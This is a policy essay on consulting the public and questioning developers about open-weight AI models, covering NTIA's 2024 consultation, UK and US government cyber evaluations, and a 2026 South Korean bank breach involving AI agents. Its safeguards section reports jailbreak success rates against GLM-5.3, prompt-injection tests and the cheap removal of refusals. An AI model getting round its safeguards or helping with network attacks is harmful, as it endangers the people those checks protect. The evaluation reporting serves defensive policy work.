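NTIA's 2024 consultation drew reports of harms that a test of dangerous abilities would have missed. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, wrote that offenders were using open models to turn innocent pictures of children into sexual ones and extort the children. It added that children were using such images to bully each other. NTIA quoted the submission in its report. Stanford HAI shared the concern about intimate images but thought it might be best to intervene downstream of the weights, for example by better tracing how people use models.

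Commenters also know what burdens developers face. EleutherAI told NTIA that money is the main limit on what open models can do, because a few rich backers can withdraw it whenever they like. An official estimating what a rule would cost a non-profit developer needs this information, which benchmarks don't provide.

The same respondents were little help in measuring the capability lag. The Center for AI Policy estimated it at 18 months, while Unlearn.AI put the lag behind OpenAI's models at six months to a year. Databricks thought the gap might be closing but gave no figure, and EleutherAI said it was hard to predict. Averaging these answers wouldn't help, because the respondents had compared different models in different ways. On biological weapons, NTIA relied heavily on an experiment that the think tank RAND had published a month before the consultation opened, so it didn't need the consultation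 to get that evidence.

Few commenters can run tests of this kind because, although the computing can be cheap, experts have to design the tasks. Someone who discovers that a model is good at helping people culture a virus also has a strong reason not to say so on a public website, and NTIA had told people to leave out confidential information. The lack of alarming test results in the comments is therefore very weak evidence that the models are safe.

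### Who takes part

NTIA received 332 comments. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, removed the duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by author.

| Author | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, universities and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

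Most of the individuals who described themselves had a direct stake in the subject, for instance as engineers, computer scientists or artists, so the large share of individuals is not good evidence of broad participation. Very few wrote as consumers, and only four of the individuals came from outside the United States, though people anywhere can download a model or be harmed by its misuse. Aaronson counted 52 questions in the notice, including the nine main ones, and most people concentrated on one or two.

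Most commenters supported open models. Aaronson contrasts this with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23 per cent supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47 per cent opposed it. The poll is also imperfect, because an advocacy group that favours regulation published it, the word "powerful" encourages cautious answers, and 30 per cent of respondents didn't know. Still, an official who had treated the comments as a vote would probably have misjudged public opinion.

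Governments can get more people to take part if they try. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared NTIA's consultation with two others on AI policy. Colombia gave people just over a week and received 73 responses, 42 of them from academics. Australia, with less than a tenth of America's population, allowed two months and received 510 submissions. It also held roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. Publicity may not fully explain Australia's higher response, because an official inquiry into an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts published its findings during the consultation.

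A government would learn more about what ordinary people value by choosing participants than by waiting for volunteers. Aaronson describes a 2022 exercise in which Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited nearly 6,000 social media users from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment. They read arguments for and against 56 proposals and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussion. A government could use this method to ask how much privacy or cheap access people would give up to make an attack less likely, though someone else would have to tell the participants how likely the attack was.

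### Mass campaigns and machine-written comments

Aaronson found only a handful of duplicates among the comments to NTIA, so mass campaigns scarcely affected that consultation. They matter more elsewhere. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 comments on one air-quality rule. It proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each one as separate technical evidence. This seems right, because a thousand copies of a letter about losing access to Llama may show that a thousand people care while making only one argument.

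AI makes such campaigns harder to spot because it can word every letter differently. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on American regulations, includes a task in which a model writes comments on proposed rules from seven points of view, including those of industry, labour and an individual. The prompt contains a short description of each group's concerns and an instruction to write in that group's voice. Agencies could use this method to find likely objections before publishing a proposal, but lobbyists could also use it to fake letters from workers or patients.

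Who wrote a comment matters more when officials are looking for personal experience than when they are looking for claims they can check. If a comment points out that a threshold would catch harmless models, an official can check that claim whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a fake account of being harmed is worthless as testimony, and it could crowd out the people whose experience officials most lack. Checking identities would help but would also deter some honest people, and a third of the individuals who wrote to NTIA did so anonymously.

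### Whether comments change the result

An agency that proposes a binding rule must consider public comments before finalizing it, and outsiders can compare the draft with the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite rejected comments to make their decisions easier to defend in court. Other studies reviewed in the paper found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

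Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and found that, for comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations supplied between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. But citations are only one form of evidence. A company that reports its own compliance costs may cite nothing and still tell officials something useful, and it can also make its case in private meetings. The sample excludes 10,452 submissions shorter than two pages, four-fifths of them from individuals, so it offers little evidence about how officials treat a short letter from a member of the public.

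NTIA's influence on its own text is harder to separate from the commenters' influence, because a request for comment has no draft to compare with the final text. Aaronson complains that NTIA "barely referred to the comments". That is unfair given the endnotes, one of which quotes 17 submissions urging the agency to focus on marginal risk. But she is right that NTIA didn't explain how the comments had affected its conclusions. All 17 of those submissions also came from organisations or groups of researchers rather than individuals.

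The comments NTIA received on marginal risk probably strengthened a view that officials already held. In its February notice, NTIA had cited a Stanford paper and asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed ones. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, said in a speech on 21 March that it had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) is from 27 March, and some of the same researchers had written the paper cited in the notice.

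The comment most clearly reflected in NTIA's text is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's warning about Evo, a biological model. Evo's developers announced it on 27 February 2024, the day after the notice appeared, so NTIA couldn't have asked about it. The centre pointed out that Evo had only 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NTIA quoted the centre and, in its *Recommendations*, used Evo as an example of why officials shouldn't judge models by their number of parameters alone. The comment added a fact to a government document, but it may not have changed what NTIA recommended, since the agency had other examples, including Llama 3 8B.

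The Australian government set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards after submissions called for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this but conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to comments.

### The 2025 Action Plan and the European Code

The consultation on President Trump's AI Action Plan was much larger. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, found that companies generally wanted light rules, though they didn't all agree, while civil society groups stressed risk and accountability.

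Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the main topics in the responses and compared them with those in the finished plan. Individuals worried mostly about what AI would do to people's lives. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Companies could have persuaded the White House, or the White House could have already agreed with them. A shared topic also doesn't prove a shared position, because a company and its critic can both write at length about security.

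The comments seem to have influenced the plan without determining it. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, found that the plan sometimes went further than commenters had suggested, for example by promising faster permits for data centres, partly through weaker environmental rules. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* acknowledges that the White House had evidently heard some experts' messages, including those about evaluating AI. Public Knowledge was attacking the plan, so it had little reason to overstate the consultation's influence.

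The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice gave participants more chances to see what became of their advice. Nearly a thousand people joined when it began on 30 September 2024. Independent experts led the work, published three drafts and invited written comments on each. The companies that build the models also had their own workshops with these experts. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider, and civil society groups objected. Comparing the drafts doesn't show who caused the change, so even this process only partly shows who influenced the text.

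It was also slow. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after its legal deadline and over nine months after work began.

### Nine months in 2024

NTIA took almost exactly as long, and its calendar shows where the time went.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the questions | 30 October 2023 to 26 February 2024 | 119 |
| Receiving comments | 26 February to 27 March | 30 |
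| Analysing them and writing the report | 27 March to 30 July | 125 |
| **Whole process** | | **274** |

President Biden's order allowed the agency 270 days, so the agency was not slow. The public comment period took only 30 of those days, or 11 per cent. Halving it would have saved 15 days and probably lost some of the more careful submissions. An agency in a hurry would gain much more by preparing its questions in advance or publishing its most urgent findings first.

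### How the UK measured the lag

The best estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

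Its first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight normally required a security expert with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

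AISI also tested the models on attacking simulated company networks. The main network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so the lag on this test was just under seven months.

The "four to seven months" therefore reflects two measurements of the same model, one on short tasks and one on long attacks, rather than a margin of error. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but in the network attacks it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't the best of its time. A government worried about somebody using AI for a whole attack may have a little longer than the lower figure suggests, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer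 such tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it can't hack.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Its networks had no active defenders, which makes them a poor guide to real attacks but matters less for comparing two models. The estimate applies only to hacking. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the lag at perhaps five to seven months in June.

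AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its result how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. The September finding about a newer Zhipu model, which the House committees cite, suggests that this took about five months.

### When the open model arrives first

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January, and officials open an inquiry that day and work at NTIA's pace. They publish their questions on 30 April. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an open model with the same ability comes out the next day. If the lag is seven months, it comes out on 1 August, when officials are about halfway through writing their report. They finish the report, which is only advisory, on 2 October, two to five months after the open model's release.

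The models would keep improving during the inquiry. AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, based on how long they would take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that could complete one-hour tasks at the start of the nine-month inquiry would have a successor that could complete nearly four-hour tasks by the end.

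This is a serious objection to holding a consultation about each new danger, but it doesn't apply to much of what consultations find. Hospitals' reasons for running models on their own computers don't change every five months, and neither does the harm that fake intimate images do. NTIA was studying policy for a whole class of models, not deciding whether to stop a particular one. Findings about what the models can do go out of date fastest, and consultations were bad at establishing those anyway.

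### Whether standing monitoring removes the delay

People who favour consulting first can reasonably reply that officials could do the slow work in advance. If they had already set the thresholds in NTIA's monitoring plan, they wouldn't need to start a new inquiry when a closed model crossed one.

Testing can be fast enough. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and AISI had published its results by the end of July. If officials need 40 days to test a new closed model and another 20 to confirm the result and choose a response, a four-month lag leaves about 60 days to bring a restriction into force. That is plenty of time if they already have the legal power, as they did when they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos offline, but far too little if Congress first has to pass a law.

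Officials could gain some time by testing closed models before release, since AISI counts the lag from the day a closed model comes out. Executive Order 14409 makes this possible when the developer agrees. Testing the open model before release would be even better, but that also requires its developer's help. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after the weights were public, when it would be too late to stop them from spreading.

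Thresholds set in advance can go out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A government that had planned its reviews around the first figure would have scheduled them too far apart. Officials would therefore have to check the lag between closed and open models continually, which takes capacity that NTIA said the government lacked. Tracking the lag also wouldn't alert them to a specialised open model like Evo, which may have no closed predecessor.

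Monitoring also needs some input that only the public can provide. AISI can measure how much of a simulated attack a model completes, but its tests can't determine how much risk is worth accepting so that a clinic can keep its patients' records on its own machines. Officials could ask the public that question every year or two, including some people chosen at random, while testing continues.

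## What a request can achieve once the weights are public

Authorities will send many of their questions to a developer after its model is available for anyone to download. The developer can still answer some of these as well as it could before release, but it can't answer others, however cooperative it is. An official who doesn't know which are which may think the developer is being evasive when it simply doesn't know the answer.

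### What the developer still knows

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has records of what data it used, what it removed and which other models this one learned from. Outsiders can't recover most of this from the weights. The list of removed topics is especially useful because testers can check it. If the developer says it removed material on dangerous viruses, a specialist can test whether the model lacks that knowledge.

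The developer also has the results of its own tests, including any it left out of the announcement. An outsider can run similar tests on the public weights, but they won't reveal what the developer knew when it decided to publish. A regulator needs that information to judge whether the developer broke the law or its own safety policy.

Known flaws are worth asking about because researchers and customers usually report them to the developer. A developer that also sells API access to the model can see how people abuse that version. This is only a rough guide to how people abuse downloaded copies, since the most careful criminals will avoid the monitored version.

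A developer's plans for its next model may be the most valuable thing it can disclose, because that model's weights are still private. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. An official who wrote to the company about GLM-5.2 in early July would still have had time to influence GLM-5.3.

### What it cannot know

A developer doesn't know who holds copies of its model, because people can pass the files on without telling anyone. Download counts help a little, but they miss those copies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian testing body, used download counts to compare the popularity of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with that of other open models. In Kimi K2 Thinking's first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

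The developer also does not know how people use the copies, since a model on a private machine sends nothing back. Some developers try to build identifying signals into a model or its output so that investigators can trace a derivative to its source. Tse and colleagues warn that these signals are harder to maintain once the weights are public. Someone must also find the derivative before investigators can trace it.

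The developer could test any one altered version of its model, but not all of them. At one an hour, day and night, Alibaba would need over 11 years to test the Qwen derivatives that Luong counted on Hugging Face, and it would still miss every version that people haven't published. Most of the public ones are probably harmless.

When a developer can't answer a question, officials can often ask a related one that it can. For example, they can ask what abuse the developer has seen through its own API instead of how many criminals use the model, a number it could only guess. They can also ask what the model did when the developer's own staff altered it, instead of what altered versions can do.

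### How well safeguards survive

When asked about misuse, a developer may describe its safeguards, but that answer is much less useful once the weights are public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks on software without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI tested only the version with its safeguards intact, so it treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

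*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64 and 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using approaches that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, chose the tests and benefits from the comparison, but parties with less at stake have found much the same. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models, and the House Committee on Homeland Security noted that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs a few thousand dollars.

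Running an open model is cheap too. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it tested alongside them.

Some safeguards should last better because users want them. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it was reading for a user. None of the publicly available attacks worked, although CAISI's own attacks did better. A company that lets the model read its email has good reason to keep this protection. But a user may want to remove the model's refusals to help with attacks on others, because those refusals protect other people from the user.

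### Why a correction may never arrive

Suppose a developer discovers in October that a model it published in August writes insecure code. It trains and publishes a corrected version, but existing copies of the August model do not change.

Each company that uses the model has to hear about the correction, download it, check that it works and replace the old version. A company that has fine-tuned the August model will usually have to repeat the fine-tuning, because the earlier fine-tuning adjusted the old weights. A company that uses another firm's derivative must wait for that firm to do all this first. DoorDash estimated that replacing an embedded model would take six months, which suggests that even a willing company may be slow.

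Honest users have a reason to want safer code, but an attacker has no reason to install a correction that removes a dangerous ability. Announcing the correction may even help the attacker by identifying which version to keep.

Hosts can do the most to get a flawed model replaced quickly, because a host that runs the model for thousands of customers can replace it for all of them at once. When a flaw is discovered, officials should therefore ask the developer which versions are affected and which hosts it has warned.

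### Testing the model instead of asking

An authority can download a published model and test what it can do, so it doesn't have to ask. CAISI has been testing Chinese open-weight models this way since 2025.

| Model | Results published | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Comparison with four American models on 19 benchmarks | Behind in nearly every category |
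| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nine benchmarks of ability, plus tests of security and safeguards | Similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and in hacking to one from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, jointly with AISI | 41 tasks in attacking software and ten attempts at a simulated company network | Well behind the best American models, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

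CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes the first of these evaluations as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. In the announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". A government that tests its rivals' products may want them to do badly, so outsiders need to see how it chose the tests. CAISI addressed this in its V4 Pro evaluation by committing to its benchmarks in advance.

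DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek could have created the better impression using only accurate scores, by picking benchmarks that suited its model.

CAISI combines its results using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about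 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

A single score hides how much a model's performance varies between tasks. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test, scoring 97 per cent against 100, but scored only 44 per cent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Hacking tests are therefore a better guide to the risk of hacking. On a benchmark of attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, while Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent.

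Testing can sometimes begin before the weights are out. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI had intended to run its usual tests after the weights were released, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The model completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

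The two institutes could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot then published the weights on schedule. The findings may not have justified a delay, since better closed models were already available, but neither institute could have imposed one.

### What a test and a report each leave out

Zhipu published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's assessment, dated 22 days after the release, covered all three. Outside testers can fill such gaps whether or not the developer agrees, and they measure every model in roughly the same way.

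Several organisations can also check the same file. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic's followed 12 days later. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result so far for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Supporters of open weights rightly count this scrutiny as a benefit.

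But even a good test depends partly on information from the developer. CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics problems, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A tester who lacks this information may underestimate a model's abilities and give false reassurance about its risks.

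Testers also find only what they look for. They can measure whether a model helps with a particular attack, but they may miss a flaw that the developer already knows about and that appears only in unusual circumstances. They also can't test the next model until they have access to it. A developer's report can cover all of this if the developer is honest, so officials should use their own test results to decide which of its answers to trust. If others can reproduce a company's published scores, its account of how it filtered the training data deserves more trust too.

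NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for this testing, which measures uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what people can do. Testing methods are a better subject for consultation than the abilities of any one model, because the methods go out of date more slowly.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Reports began to emerge on 30 September 2026 that hackers had broken into South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks affected at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. About 25,000 of them were customers of Shinhan Bank, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. The police opened a full investigation,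 and President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs that AI agents were used in at least some of the attacks.

The evidence about which models the hackers used comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found one attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, along with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that uses AI to probe networks for weaknesses. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Nobody has confirmed who the attacker was, how far the breaches went or how much data the attacker took.

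An open-weight model therefore likely helped with some of the breaches, but it isn't clear that the attacker needed open weights. If the attacker reached V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have watched the account and closed it, just as the developer of a closed model could. If the model was running on the attacker's own server, DeepSeek could have done nothing. The police should ask DeepSeek and xAI for any account records, though these would help catch the attacker rather than prevent the attack.

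Before the release, someone could have asked DeepSeek what V4.1-Flash could do when combined with a program like ARTEX. An alarming answer might have persuaded DeepSeek to wait, but South Korea had no obvious way to make DeepSeek answer. The attacker was also already using two other models, so a delay would probably have affected which model the attacker chose more than it affected the outcome.

Testing might not have given a specific warning either. CAISI had examined V4 Pro in April and published its findings on GLM-5.3 about two weeks before the breaches became known, but V4.1-Flash doesn't appear in NIST's list of CAISI evaluations. Testers naturally concentrate on the most capable models, but a criminal may prefer a cheap one that is good enough.

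ARTEX's developers could have said what the program was good at breaking into, but they would have had as little control over downloaded copies as DeepSeek has over its weights. Because the program was free, a bank could have run it against its own systems instead of asking the developers.

The most promising request would have been for South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service to ask every bank which of its secondary systems could reach customer data, and what happened when the bank attacked those systems with freely available AI tools. The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026) reports that the attackers probably got into Shinhan through one such system, a service for loan recruiters. CrowdStrike also identified a mobile system that another bank's employees used for work. The regulator has authority over the banks, and the banks could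 have fixed what they found.

The regulator ordered emergency inspections only after the attack. AISI had warned in July that defenders had a short time to prepare, so an inquiry in early August would have given the banks nearly two months. The attack affected 25,000 customers at Shinhan and 89 at Hana, which suggests that the damage depended heavily on what each system exposed, although the attacker may have spent longer on Shinhan. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) also treats the banks' outdated defences as part of the problem. A bank could have replied with a reassuring test of its main systems, so the regulator would have had to ask about the secondary ones by name.

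### What late answers are still good for

People who favour questioning developers can fairly argue that the answers are still useful after an attack, because more attacks usually follow. By 6 October, investigators had identified 33 internet addresses that the South Korean hackers used, and CrowdStrike described the attacker's tools and servers the next day. Other banks could then search their own records for the same signs. A developer that explains in November how attackers have been abusing its model can help those banks in the same way.

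Defenders can also use an open model once they know what it does well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach by OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Fixing software flaws also protects against people who download a model later. Anthropic says partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone running GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the ones that software companies have fixed.

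Questions asked after a model's release may also affect the next release. In July, CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2. In August, Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* included results on 869 tasks in attacking software, under two time limits. Zhipu also staged the release, holding back the weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

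CAISI's report may have contributed to Zhipu's caution, but the company had other reasons to be careful. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and Zhipu's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Zhipu said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, though it couldn't enforce this once the weights were public. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the extra time hadn't produced strong safeguards.

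Zhipu disclosed more about GLM-5.3 and waited a little longer, then published a more dangerous model. An official writing to the company today could still ask what it knew in August, but would do better to ask what it plans to publish next and when.
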